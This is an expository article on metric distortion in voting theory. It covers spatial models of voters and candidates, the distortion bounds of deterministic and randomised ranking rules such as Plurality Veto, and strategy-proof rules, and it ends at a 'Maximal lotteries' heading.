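# Metric distortion in voting and what strategy-proof rules can achieve with spatial preferences

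## Voters and candidates as points in a space

Metric distortion measures how badly a voting rule can choose when ballots leave out how strongly voters feel. The theory represents voters and candidates as points in a space and assumes that each voter prefers nearer candidates. The best candidate is the one with the smallest total distance to the voters. Most ballots record only a ranking or a single name, so a rule must pick a winner without the distances. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of its winner's total distance to the best candidate's. A related question is how nearly a rule can match the best candidate's total distance if no voter can ever gain by lying.

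The idea of treating voters as points in a space comes from economics. In *Stability in Competition*, Hotelling (1929) spread buyers evenly along a line, such as a main street or a railroad, and concluded that two sellers competing for them would crowd together. He added that distance could be figurative, since cider drinkers can be placed on a line by how sour they like their cider, and voters can be placed on a line too. He thought the same crowding explained why the Republican and Democratic platforms looked so alike. Hinich and Munger (1997), in *The spatial model of Downs and Black*, credit Anthony Downs and Duncan Black with bringing the idea into the study of politics. Downs's 1957 model, as Mellacher describes it, places voters on a single ideological dimension, such as left to right, and has parties that want only to win. Black had shown in 1948 that if each voter has a favourite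 point on such a line and likes options less as they move away from it on either side, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that this result does not carry over to candidates who differ in more than one dimension.

In metric distortion, the candidates' positions are fixed, whereas Hotelling's sellers and Downs's parties choose theirs. Any strategic behavior comes from the voters. *On Voting and Facility Location*, by Feldman, Fiat and Golomb, gives the example of a town that plans to build a public library on a street. Every resident wants it as near as possible, but only some plots are suitable, and those plots are the candidates. The street could also represent a political spectrum or the range of temperatures for a shared air conditioner.

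### Definitions

A *metric* is a function d that gives the distance between any two points. Distances are never negative, the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x, and the triangle inequality holds: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The standard definition also requires different points to be a positive distance apart. Work on voting drops this condition because a voter and a candidate can hold the same position, so some authors use the term *pseudometric*. The points need not lie on a line or in a plane, and any distances that satisfy these conditions are allowed. Charikar and Ramakrishnan (2021), in *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice*, explain that the triangle inequality means that if a voter is close to two candidates, those candidates cannot be too far from each other.

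An election has n voters and m candidates. Suppose for now that each voter casts one ballot ranking all the candidates. A metric d is *consistent* with the ballots if every voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest, so that d(v, a) ≤ d(v, b) whenever voter v ranks a above b. A voter equally far from two candidates may rank them in either order.

The *social cost* of a candidate is the average distance from the voters to that candidate. (Some authors take the sum. The number of voters is fixed within an election, so the ratios come out the same.) A randomised rule outputs a *lottery*, a probability distribution over the candidates, and draws the winner from it; the social cost of a lottery is the expected social cost of the winner. The *distortion* of a rule f is then

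$$\text{distortion}(f)\;=\;\sup_{E}\;\sup_{d\ \text{consistent with}\ E}\;\frac{SC_d(f(E))}{\min_{c}\,SC_d(c)}$$

where E is an election, f(E) is the rule's winner or lottery, SC is social cost under the metric d, and sup stands for the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best candidate. Doubling every distance leaves the ratio alone, so units do not matter. There is no ratio when the best candidate costs nothing, but the guarantee covers that case too. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, add the same tiny amount to every distance, which upsets neither the triangle inequality nor the rankings, and let it shrink to zero.

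### Two voters, two candidates

Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl introduced the framework in 2015, starting from a simple case in which voter 1 ranks candidate a above candidate b and voter 2 ranks b above a. Charikar and Ramakrishnan place a at 0 and b at 2 on a line and describe two arrangements of the voters that both fit these rankings.

| | Voter 1 stands at | Voter 2 stands at | Social cost of a | Social cost of b |
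|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Second arrangement | 1 | 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

In each arrangement, one voter is at the same point as a candidate and the other is halfway between the two candidates, indifferent. A deterministic rule must choose a winner from the ballots alone. If it chooses a, the second arrangement may be the true one, and then a's total distance to the voters is three times b's. If it chooses b, the same problem arises in the first arrangement, with a and b swapped. So no deterministic rule has distortion below 3. The argument doesn't depend on an exact tie, since the ratio is still 2.96 if the indifferent voter moves a hundredth of a unit towards the candidate she ranked first.

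By the triangle inequality, the ratio also cannot exceed 3 for these ballots. Suppose the rule elects a, and b is the better candidate. Voter 1 prefers a, so d(1, a) ≤ d(1, b), and therefore d(a, b) ≤ d(1, a) + d(1, b) ≤ 2d(1, b). Voter 2's distance to a is at most her distance to b plus d(a, b). Summing over both voters, the total distance to a is at most the total distance to b plus 2d(1, b), which is at most three times the total distance to b.

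A fair coin does better, with an expected cost of 1 in either arrangement, twice the optimum. A biased coin does worse than a fair one in one of the two arrangements. If a wins with probability p, the ratio of expected cost to the optimum is 3 − 2p in the first arrangement and 1 + 2p in the second, and the larger of these is smallest at p = 1/2. So no randomised rule has distortion below 2. Across elections of every size, the lowest possible distortion is still 3 for deterministic rules, which several known rules achieve, and slightly above 2 for randomised rules.

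### Missing information and dishonest voters

All the voters in that example were honest. The loss came entirely from the ballots' omission of each voter's *intensity*, meaning how strongly she prefers one candidate to another. A rule with access to the positions of all voters and candidates could choose the candidate with the smallest total distance to the voters and have distortion 1.

A rule that uses voters' positions would have to learn them from the voters, who may have reason to misreport them. Suppose a library can be built on one of two plots on a street, at 0 and 200 metres, and two residents live at 20 and 110 metres. The total walking distance is 130 metres for the plot at 0 and 270 metres for the other, so a rule that minimises the reported total picks the plot at 0. The resident at 110 metres would prefer the other plot, which is 90 metres from her door. If she claims to live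 at 200 metres, the reported totals become 220 and 180, and the library goes to the far plot. She saves 20 metres, and the true total more than doubles. A rule that removes this incentive may sometimes have to pass over the best candidate, even if ballots reported every distance. Feldman and colleagues measure this loss and the loss from ballots that omit distances with the same worst-case ratio, so "distortion" can refer to either loss or to the two combined.

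Feldman and colleagues note that if voters could be charged payments, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism would select the optimal candidate and make honesty always a voter's best policy. Elections bar such payments for ethical and legal reasons, so the theory excludes them.

Voting rules can use ballots that collect different amounts of information. On a *single-candidate ballot*, a voter names only her favourite. On a *ranking ballot*, she orders all the candidates, and on a *location ballot*, she reports her exact position. When the candidates' positions are known, a voter's location determines her ranking, ties aside, and her ranking determines her favourite. A rule with more detailed ballots can therefore copy any rule with less detailed ones by ignoring the extra information. Less detailed ballots can still be preferable, because a voter may not know her position precisely or may not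 want to reveal it. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) gives similar reasons, mental effort and privacy, for asking voters for rankings instead of numerical utilities.

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. For a deterministic rule, gaining means bringing the winner closer. For a rule that picks its winner by lottery, the condition has a weaker and a stronger form. The rule is *truthful in expectation* if a false report never lowers a voter's expected distance to the winner. It is *universally truthful* if it is a random choice among deterministic strategy-proof rules, so that no voter could gain by lying even if she knew which rule would be drawn. Random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, is universally truthful because, whichever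 voter is drawn, nobody could have done better by lying.

Every universally truthful rule is truthful in expectation, but the converse is false. Suppose the candidates are at 0, 6 and 8 on a line, and one fixed voter's reported location determines whether the candidate at 6 wins or a fair coin picks between the candidates at 0 and 8. The rule chooses whichever option has the smaller expected distance from her reported location, so she has no reason to lie before the coin is flipped. A voter at 0 gets the coin flip, which has an expected distance of 4 instead of 6. If the coin then picks the candidate at 8, she would have done better by reporting 6. A voter at 2.5 ranks the candidates in the same order but gets the candidate at 6, because 3.5 is less than the coin flip's expected distance of 4. The outcome therefore depends on how strongly the voter prefers some candidates to others, which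 a ranking ballot doesn't record.

Results also differ in the information available to the rule before anyone votes. Feldman and colleagues treat the candidates' positions as public and only the voters' positions as private. In the standard metric distortion setting, the rule has no distances, not even those between candidates. Charikar and Ramakrishnan justify this for politics by noting that the space of opinions may be too complex or too abstract to measure well enough, so some information about preferences, such as a ranking, is the best one can collect. A guarantee for a line with known candidates is therefore easier to give than one for an arbitrary unknown space, and the two bounds are not directly comparable.

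### Distortion without a metric

Procaccia and Rosenschein defined distortion in 2006, before the metric version existed, for voters who have a numerical utility for each candidate but report only their ranking. The aim is to maximise social welfare, the sum of the voters' utilities, and the distortion is the welfare from the best candidate divided by the welfare from the actual winner. This ratio has no upper limit if utilities are unrestricted, because a single voter's utilities could outweigh everyone else's. The usual restriction is that each voter's utilities add up to 1.

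Even then the loss grows with the number of candidates. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) sketch the argument in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, and an example with 10 candidates and 80 voters illustrates it. Eight of the candidates are each the first choice of ten voters, and the other two, y and z, are each the second choice of 40. Suppose the rule elects x, one of the eight, and that x's supporters rank z second. These ten voters might value all ten candidates at 1/10 each, while the 40 voters who rank y second value y and their own favourite at 1/2 each, and the remaining 30 value only their favourite. Then x's welfare is 10 × 1/10 = 1, and y's is 40 × 1/2 + 10 × 1/10 = 21. Electing y or z does not avoid the problem, because if every voter values only her first choice, the welfare of y and z is zero.

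For m candidates, the same construction gives a loss of order m² for every deterministic rule. Plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places, has a loss of at most that order. At least n/m of the n voters rank its winner first, and each of them gets utility of at least 1/m from that candidate, so the winner's welfare is at least n/m². No candidate's welfare can exceed n.

Randomised rules can guarantee a lower ratio than deterministic ones. Choosing a candidate uniformly at random guarantees a ratio of at most m, because the candidates' total utilities add up to n. Ebadian and colleagues found a rule with a ratio of order √m, and Boutilier and colleagues had earlier proved that no rule can achieve a lower order.

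When voters and candidates share a metric, the bounds of 3 and a little over 2 hold for any number of candidates because of the triangle inequality. A voter who is equally far from two candidates that lie far apart must be far from both. She is far from the winner whichever of them wins, so even the best candidate cannot have a low total distance. The ten lukewarm supporters of x guarantee no such minimum total. The two kinds of ratio are not exactly equivalent, since one divides distances and the other divides benefits, but it is still fair to compare whether the loss grows with the number of candidates.

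### Whether preferences are distances

All of this assumes that voters' costs behave like distances, which political scientists have questioned. The proximity models they use to place voters and legislators on a map need a proper distance function to make sense, as *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025) explains. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (2022) cites an analysis by Henry and Mourifié suggesting that ordinary straight-line distance, the simplest choice, is not consistent with real voting data. It also cites several works that prefer the L¹ distance, which adds up the differences on each issue.

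*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) replies that nobody has to assume a particular space. The rule is not given the metric, so to have low distortion it must choose one candidate who is nearly optimal in every metric consistent with the voters' rankings. This seems to me to answer the objection to Euclidean distance, since L¹ distance is also a metric.

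Any set of rankings is consistent with the assumption that voters and candidates are points in a metric space. Each voter can be assigned distances to the candidates that lie between 1 and 2 and increase down her ranking, with all other distances set to 2. No distance exceeds 2 and any two add up to at least 2, so the triangle inequality holds. Cai and colleagues cite a result by Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy that a rule with distortion D for average cost has distortion at most D + 2 for a wide class of other ways to combine the voters' costs, including taking the largest single distance.

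Voters' costs may not fit any metric. Charikar and Ramakrishnan mention single-issue voters as a possible case. Suppose voter 1 cares about only one issue, on which she agrees with both a and b, so either winner costs her nothing. Voter 2 agrees with a on everything and detests b, so a costs voter 2 nothing and b costs 10. No metric allows these costs, because a voter at distance zero from both candidates forces a and b to the same point, and voter 2 would then have to be equally far from both. Voter 1 may happen to list b first, which gives each candidate one vote. If the rule then elects b, the total cost is 10, whereas electing a would have cost nothing.

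## Deterministic rules that see only rankings

Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved in 2015 that no deterministic rule can guarantee distortion below 3. They also worked out the distortion of rules that people already use. The best of these had distortion 5, and the distortion of several others grew without limit as the number of candidates increased. Five years later, researchers found a rule that achieves 3.

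### Plurality, Borda and single transferable vote

Plurality fails when good candidates split the vote. *Social Choice Under Metric Preferences* (Skowron and Elkind, 2017) describes a family of elections on a line that includes the following case. Four candidates stand at 1 and a fifth, r, stands at −1. Forty voters also stand at 1, and each of the four candidates there gets ten of their first-place votes. Eleven voters stand at 0, equally far from every candidate, and happen to rank r first. Plurality elects r with eleven votes. The voters' total distance to r is 11 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 91, and their total distance to any other candidate is 11, so the ratio is about 8.3. In larger electorates where r still leads by a single vote, the ratio approaches 9, and with m candidates it approaches 2m − 1.

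Plurality can't do worse than 2m − 1, because of a lemma that reappears in most of the later work. It extends the two-voter argument for 3 to any split of the votes. Take social cost as a sum, and suppose that a fraction q of the n voters prefer x to y. As in the two-voter case, each of them is at least half of d(x, y) away from y, so together they make SC(y) at least qn·d(x, y)/2. Each of the remaining (1 − q)n voters is at most d(x, y) farther from x than from y. Therefore

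$$SC(x)\;\le\;SC(y)+(1-q)\,n\,d(x,y)\;\le\;\left(\frac{2}{q}-1\right)SC(y)$$

With n voters and m candidates, a plurality winner has at least n/m first-place votes. The fraction q of voters who prefer the winner to any given rival is therefore at least 1/m, so the winner's distortion is at most 2m − 1. A *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who beats or ties every other candidate in a head-to-head majority vote, has q of at least 1/2, so its distortion is at most 3.

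The Borda rule gives a candidate m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to zero. It uses the whole ranking and still has distortion of at least 2m − 1, for nearly the opposite reason. In an example with the same voters, one candidate, a, is at 1 and four are at −1. The forty voters at 1 all rank a first and b, one of the four, second. The eleven voters at 0 rank b first and a last. Then a gets 160 points and b gets 44 + 120 = 164, so Borda elects b, whose total distance is again 91 against 11 for a. Because the other three candidates at −1 are ranked between b and a on the eleven ballots, b gains four points on a from each of those ballots, while a gains only one point on b from each of the other forty.

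Electing the candidate with the fewest last places is worse still, since the best candidate can lose because a single voter ranks it last. This rule's distortion grows with the number of voters, even if the number of candidates stays fixed. Skowron and Elkind showed that every rule that assigns points by position has distortion of at least 1 + 2√(ln m − 1), so none has constant distortion. The harmonic rule, which gives 1/j points for a j-th place, does better than plurality and Borda, but only by a factor that grows very slowly with m.

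Single transferable vote avoids much of the vote-splitting. It removes the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to their next choices, and repeats until one candidate is left. In the plurality example, the forty votes stay among the four candidates at 1, and r loses. Skowron and Elkind proved that the rule's distortion grows at most like ln m and at least like √(ln m). The rule does better in simple spaces such as a line, where *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (2021) bounds its distortion by 15 for any number of candidates. Plurality's distortion is linear in m even on a line.

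### Majority contests, from 5 to 2 + √5

A Condorcet winner has distortion at most 3, but there may not be one. If three voters rank a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. The Copeland rule elects whoever wins the most head-to-head contests. If no head-to-head contest is tied, then for every other candidate b, the Copeland winner a either beats b or beats some c who beats b. Otherwise b would beat a and everyone a beats, and so would have more wins than a. Candidates with this property form the *uncovered set*.

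Applying the lemma twice, from a to c and from c to b, would give only a bound of 3 × 3 = 9, but the true figure is 5. Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, use an argument that becomes short in this case. Suppose at least half the voters prefer a to c and at least half prefer c to b, and write D = d(a, b) and e = d(b, c).

- A voter who prefers c to b is at least e/2 from b, as in the lemma.
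- A voter who prefers a to c has D ≤ d(v, a) + d(v, b) ≤ d(v, c) + d(v, b) ≤ 2d(v, b) + e, so she is at least (D − e)/2 from b.
- A voter with both preferences also prefers a to b, so she is at least D/2 from b, which is the sum of the two amounts.

If e is less than D, summing over the voters gives SC(b) ≥ (n/2)(D − e)/2 + (n/2)(e/2) = nD/4. If e is at least D, the voters who prefer c to b contribute at least nD/4 on their own. No voter is more than D farther from a than from b, so SC(a) ≤ SC(b) + nD ≤ 5·SC(b).

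The Copeland rule treats a 51–49 win like a 99–1 win. A table of known bounds in Frank and Lederer's *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* lists 5 as the best guarantee for a deterministic rule that knows only who won each contest. Munagala and Wang used the margins as well. They elect a candidate a such that, for every other b, either at least 38.2% of the voters prefer a to b, or there is some c such that at least 38.2% prefer a to c and at least 61.8% prefer c to b. They proved that such a candidate always exists. In the first case, the lemma gives a bound of 2/0.382 − 1 ≈ 4.236. In the second, a longer version of the argument for 5 gives 1 + 2/0.618, which is the same number. The percentages come from the golden ratio, which makes both bounds exactly 2 + √5.

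Munagala and Wang's rule was the first with distortion below 5. It disproved a conjecture that no rule could beat 5 using only pairwise tallies, meaning the number of voters who prefer x to y for each pair. They also showed that changing the percentages in their rule would not help. *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives a different kind of rule that uses the same tallies and has distortion 3.9312. It also proves that no deterministic rule using only these tallies can get below 3.1128, even with just five candidates. A deterministic rule that reaches 3 therefore has to use information in the rankings that pairwise tallies leave out.

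### Bounds from flows

The proofs of 5 and 2 + √5 go case by case through the possible distances. *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* (Kempe, 2019) gives a more systematic method. For given ballots, a winner w and a candidate x* assumed to be the best, the method looks for the distances that make SC(w) as large as possible while keeping SC(x*) at 1. The distances must obey the triangle inequality and fit the rankings. All these conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently. Solving it for every pair of candidates, and electing the w whose worst case is mildest, gives a rule that no other deterministic rule can beat on any set of ballots. However, solving the program for individual elections doesn't reveal the worst case over all elections.

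Every linear program of this kind has a dual, and any valid solution of the dual gives an upper bound on the original program's optimal value. Kempe read the dual as a flow through a grid with one node for each pair of a voter and a candidate. One unit of flow starts at the node (v, w) of every voter v, and all of it must end at nodes for x*. Flow may move from (v, x) to (v, y) if v ranks x above y, and it may cross from one voter to another at the same candidate. A voter's charge is the flow that ends at her x* node, plus all flow that crosses into or out of her nodes for other candidates. For any such flow, the largest charge on any voter is an upper bound on SC(w)/SC(x*) in every consistent metric.

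If each candidate in a chain of ℓ is preferred to the next by at least half the voters, Kempe's flow shows that the voters' total distance to the first is at most 2ℓ − 1 times their total distance to the last. Chains of two and three candidates give the familiar bounds of 3 and 5. With unequal majorities, the same construction gives a bound of 2 + √5.

Kempe used longer chains to settle the distortion of two other rules. Ranked Pairs goes through the head-to-head contests from the most lopsided to the closest, keeps each result unless it would complete a cycle, and elects the candidate with no loss among the results it kept. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl had conjectured that its distortion is 3, but Ashish Goel and colleagues had already shown that it is at least 5. Kempe proved that it grows like the square root of the number of candidates, because the chain of strong majorities leading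 from the winner to a rival can be long. The Schulze method, which some organisations use for their elections, compares candidates by the weakest link in such chains, and its distortion grows at the same rate.

### A pairing of voters that certifies 3

The flow picture also suggests a condition that would guarantee a winner w distortion at most 3. Suppose each voter i can be assigned a partner j, possibly herself, so that everyone is the partner of exactly one voter. Suppose also that for each such pair there is a candidate c such that i likes w at least as much as c, and j likes c at least as much as x*. Then i's unit of flow can go down her own ranking from w to c, cross to j, and go down j's ranking to x*. Each voter sends at most one unit across, receives at most one and absorbs one, so her charge is at most 3.

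Munagala and Wang reached the same condition independently. They and Kempe both conjectured that every election has a candidate w who satisfies it against every possible x*. Munagala and Wang checked elections with up to 14 voters and candidates combined, and Kempe checked elections with up to seven candidates.

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, proved the conjecture by showing that a stronger condition can always be met, in which c must be j's favourite. Since j likes her favourite at least as much as any x*, one pairing works against all rivals. Their rule, Plurality Matching, elects a candidate w for whom the voters can be paired so that every voter likes w at least as much as her partner's favourite.

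It isn't obvious that such a candidate exists. By Hall's theorem, a standard result about pairings, a candidate w fails exactly when some group of voters outnumbers the combined first-place votes for w and for every candidate that someone in the group ranks below w. Here is a small election in which one candidate fails.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | a, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
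| 4 | c, b, a |
| 5 | c, b, a |

Voters 3, 4 and 5 rank a last, so each would need a partner whose favourite is a. Only voters 1 and 2 qualify, so a fails. Candidate b passes because voters 1 and 2 can take voters 4 and 5 as partners, voters 3 and 4 can take voters 1 and 2, and voter 5 can take voter 3.

Gkatzelis and colleagues showed that some candidate always passes. Their proof assumes a smallest election in which every candidate fails and derives a contradiction from a still smaller one. Their result is more general, since it allows any weights on voters and candidates. To choose a winner, though, one still has to go through the candidates one at a time and test whether the pairing exists. A computer does this quickly, but the procedure would be hard to explain to voters.

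### Plurality Veto

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2022), in *PLURALITYVETO*, replaced the search with a procedure that produces the winner and the pairing together.

1. Each candidate starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first.
2. The voters take turns in some order. Each voter removes one point from the candidate she likes least among those who still have points.
3. The candidate who loses its last point at the very end wins.

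There are n points and n voters, so every voter has a turn and no points remain at the end. The count for the five ballots above, with the voters in numerical order, goes as follows.

| Voter | Points before her turn (a, b, c) | Removes a point from | Who gave that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 2 | c | voter 4 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 1 | c | voter 5 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | a | voter 1 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0 | a | voter 2 |
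| 5 | 0, 1, 0 | b | voter 3 |

Candidate b wins, although it has the fewest first places, because no voter ranks it last. It keeps its point while voters on the two sides remove points from each other's favourites. In the example where plurality elects r, this rule elects one of the four good candidates, whatever order the voters take their turns in. Each of the forty voters at 1 removes a point from r as long as it has any, and it has only eleven.

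The proof that the distortion is at most 3 takes three steps. Let w be the winner and o the best candidate.

First, if we treat each point as belonging to the voter who gave it, the vetoes pair each voter i with the voter j whose point i removes. Each point disappears exactly once, so each voter is the partner of exactly one voter, as in the last column of the table.

Second, i likes w at least as much as j's favourite, top(j). Voter i removed a point from top(j) because it was i's least preferred among the candidates with points. The winner w was also one of those candidates, since it has points before every veto. So d(i, w) ≤ d(i, top(j)).

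Third, going from i to top(j) by way of o and j gives an upper bound on that distance:

$$d(i,w)\;\le\;d(i,\mathrm{top}(j))\;\le\;d(i,o)+d(o,j)+d(j,\mathrm{top}(j))\;\le\;d(i,o)+2\,d(j,o)$$

The last inequality holds because j is at least as close to her favourite as to o. Summed over all voters i, the first term is SC(o). The second is 2·SC(o), because each voter is a partner exactly once. Therefore SC(w) ≤ 3·SC(o).

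The second and third steps use only the pairing, so the proof also covers any winner of Plurality Matching. A distortion of at most 3 doesn't guarantee such a pairing, however. Gkatzelis and colleagues found elections in which a Condorcet winner has none, even though its distortion is at most 3 by the lemma.

The guarantee improves when voters have clear favourites. If every voter is at most α times as far from her favourite as from any other candidate, with α between 0 and 1, the final term in the inequality shrinks and the bound becomes 2 + α. When a group elects one of its own members and every member ranks herself first, α is 0 and the bound is 2. Gkatzelis and colleagues proved that with many candidates no deterministic rule can do noticeably better than 2 + α.

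### The order of the vetoes, and later versions

A voting rule is *anonymous* if swapping ballots between voters never changes the result. Plurality Veto isn't anonymous, which is a serious defect. In the five-voter election, if voters 3, 4 and 5 go first, voters 3 and 4 remove both of a's points, voter 5 removes b's only point, and c wins, even though a majority prefers b to c. Sorting the ballots by their content before the vetoes would make the rule anonymous, but it would then favour some candidates over others because of their names, as Kizilkaya and Kempe point out in a later paper.

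That paper, *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023), removes the order. In Simultaneous Veto, all voters veto at once over one unit of time, each draining points at rate 1 from her least preferred remaining candidate. A candidate with no points left is eliminated only if some voter is still vetoing it. In the five-voter election, voters 3, 4 and 5 drain a's two points by time 2/3. Voters 4 and 5 then start vetoing b, while voter 3 joins voters 1 and 2 in vetoing c, which is eliminated at time 8/9. Candidate b still has 5/9 of a point, which lasts until time 1, so b is the only winner.

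With two voters who disagree about two candidates, both candidates run out at exactly time 1 and the rule declares a tie. Every tied winner has distortion at most 3, and one additional voter can break the tie in favour of any winner by ranking it first. The rule is also monotonic, so moving a winner up on a ballot never makes it lose. A candidate whom a strict majority ranks last cannot win.

However, Simultaneous Veto can include a candidate among its tied winners even when every voter prefers another candidate. If one voter ranks a, b, c, d and the other ranks d, b, c, a, each vetoes the other's favourite throughout, nobody vetoes b or c, and all four candidates tie, although both voters prefer b to c. Kizilkaya and Kempe show that this can happen only when neither the dominated candidate nor the one everybody prefers to it has any first places. Removing dominated candidates from the list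 of winners would fix this, but the set of tied winners would no longer be convex. Convexity prevents a rule from declaring a tie between extreme candidates while leaving out a moderate between them. Simultaneous Veto can also pass over a Condorcet winner. This is easier to fix, because electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one keeps the guarantee of 3.

A rule built to minimise total distance can leave minorities with a very bad outcome. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) gives each voter k vetoes and k points, one point for each of her top k candidates. If more than a fraction s/k of the voters rank the same s candidates below all others, none of those candidates can win. The distortion rises to 2k + 1 when k is less than the number of candidates. So with three or more candidates, two points and two vetoes per voter already bring the guarantee back to 5.

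Plurality Veto is also hard to run without full rankings in advance, because each voter has to wait for her turn to learn which candidates still have points, and an election takes as many rounds as there are voters. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) groups the voters by favourite candidate, runs many small Plurality Veto elections in parallel among the favourites of different groups, and sends the winners on to further elections. In the proof above, the distance from j to her favourite is replaced by her distance to the best candidate who has advanced so far. Each level of elections therefore adds at most 2 to the distortion, and r rounds guarantee a distortion of at most 2r − 1. Two rounds are enough for 3 if voters first report their favourites and then rank everyone who was somebody's favourite.

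All these guarantees assume that the rankings match the distances exactly and that voters report them honestly, which they may have reason not to do. Honest mistakes can also weaken the guarantees. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) studies voters who rank candidates randomly but are more likely to place nearer ones higher. Under a standard model of this kind, the distortion of Plurality Veto is no longer constant but grows at least as fast as a fixed power of the number of candidates, even with very many voters.

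## Randomised rules that see only rankings

A lottery can beat the bound of 3 that limits deterministic rules. When two voters disagree about two candidates, a fair coin has distortion 2. In larger elections the simplest lottery is random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. Its distortion is 3 − 2/n with n voters, so its advantage over deterministic rules vanishes as the electorate grows. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala conjectured in 2017 that some lottery would reach 2 in every election. The conjecture is false, but the best possible distortion is close to 2, between 2.1126 and 2.1248. Until August 2026 the best rule known had distortion 2.753.

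Charikar, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier*, point out that elections often settle ties by lot and that some citizens' assemblies draw their members at random. Few countries would choose a president by lottery, but the probabilities can also represent shares, such as the shares of a budget that go to competing projects. The expected distance is then an average distance weighted by those shares.

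### An election in which no lottery reaches 2

Twenty voters rank three candidates. Candidate c is a compromise whom almost everyone ranks second.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | a, c, b |
| 9 | b, c, a |
| 1 | c, a, b |
| 1 | c, b, a |

Charikar and Ramakrishnan refuted the conjecture with a family of metrics, each of which favours one candidate as much as possible. In the metric that favours a, voters who rank a first are at distance 0 from a, and everyone else is at distance 1. Candidates a voter ranks above a are as far from her as a is, and those she ranks below a are 2 units farther. All distances between voters and candidates are therefore 0, 1, 2 or 3, and they satisfy the triangle inequality. The voters' total distances in the three metrics are as follows.

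| Metric that favours | Total distance to a | Total distance to b | Total distance to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | 31 | 29 |
| b | 31 | 11 | 29 |
| c | 40 | 40 | 18 |

Suppose a lottery elects a or b with combined probability s, and c otherwise. The average of its ratios in the metrics that favour a and b is (29 − 8s)/11, so at least one of the two ratios is that large. Its ratio in the metric that favours c is (18 + 22s)/18. The first expression falls as s rises and the second grows, and they are equal at s ≈ 0.84, where both are about 2.026. No lottery therefore has distortion below 2.025 on these ballots. Electing the compromise c is a poor choice if the supporters of a or b feel strongly and a good one if they don't, and the ballots don't show which is the case.

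This election is almost the worst one possible with three candidates. Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved that the best distortion a randomised rule can guarantee with three candidates is about 2.0261. Their lower bound rises to 2.0496 with four candidates and approaches 2.1126 as the number of candidates grows. Pulyassary and Swamy, in *On the Randomized Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2021), independently refuted the conjecture with a weaker lower bound of 2.0631. Charikar and Ramakrishnan conjectured that their own bounds are exact for every number of candidates. As evidence, they showed that some rule would have distortion of at most 2.1397 if the true metric always belonged to their family of metrics.

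### Reducing a metric to one number per candidate

An upper bound on distortion must hold in every metric consistent with the rankings, while a few bad metrics are enough to prove a lower bound. Charikar and Ramakrishnan found a smaller set of metrics, which they called *biased metrics*, that always contains a worst case.

Take any consistent metric, let o be the best candidate, and write ρ(c) for the distance from o to candidate c. Suppose a voter v prefers c to c′. By the triangle inequality,

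$$\rho(c)\le d(v,o)+d(v,c)\le d(v,o)+d(v,c')\le 2\,d(v,o)+\rho(c')$$

So v must be at least half of ρ(c) − ρ(c′) away from o. Her distance to a candidate b also has an upper limit. If she ranks c no higher than b, then d(v, b) ≤ d(v, c) ≤ d(v, o) + ρ(c). A biased metric makes both limits exact:

$$d(v,o)=\tfrac12\max_{c\,\succeq_v\,c'}\big(\rho(c)-\rho(c')\big),\qquad d(v,b)-d(v,o)=\min_{c\,\preceq_v\,b}\rho(c)$$

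Here c ⪰ᵥ c′ means that v ranks c above c′ or that c = c′. The biased metric places voters as close to o as their rankings allow, and makes every other candidate farther from them than o by as much as the rankings allow. Replacing the original metric with the biased one therefore never lowers a lottery's ratio. Charikar and Ramakrishnan also checked that the biased metric is always a valid metric consistent with the rankings.

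For example, let ρ(b) = 2 and ρ(c) = 3, and take three voters.

| Ranking | Distance to o | Distance to b | Distance to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| o, b, c | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| o, c, b | 1/2 | 5/2 | 5/2 |
| b, o, c | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The voter with ranking o, c, b can't be located at o, even though o is her favourite, because b is closer to o than c is. The total distances are 1.5 for o, 5.5 for b and 9.5 for c. The metrics with distances 0 to 3 are the special case in which ρ equals 2 for every candidate except o.

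Finding the distortion of a lottery on given ballots now requires searching only over o and the numbers ρ. Let Lᵥ be the expected extra distance that voter v suffers because the lottery may not elect o, and let Rᵥ be twice her distance to o. The lottery has distortion at most 1 + 2λ exactly when, for every o and every ρ, the average of Lᵥ over the voters is at most λ times the average of Rᵥ.

### Maximal lotteries

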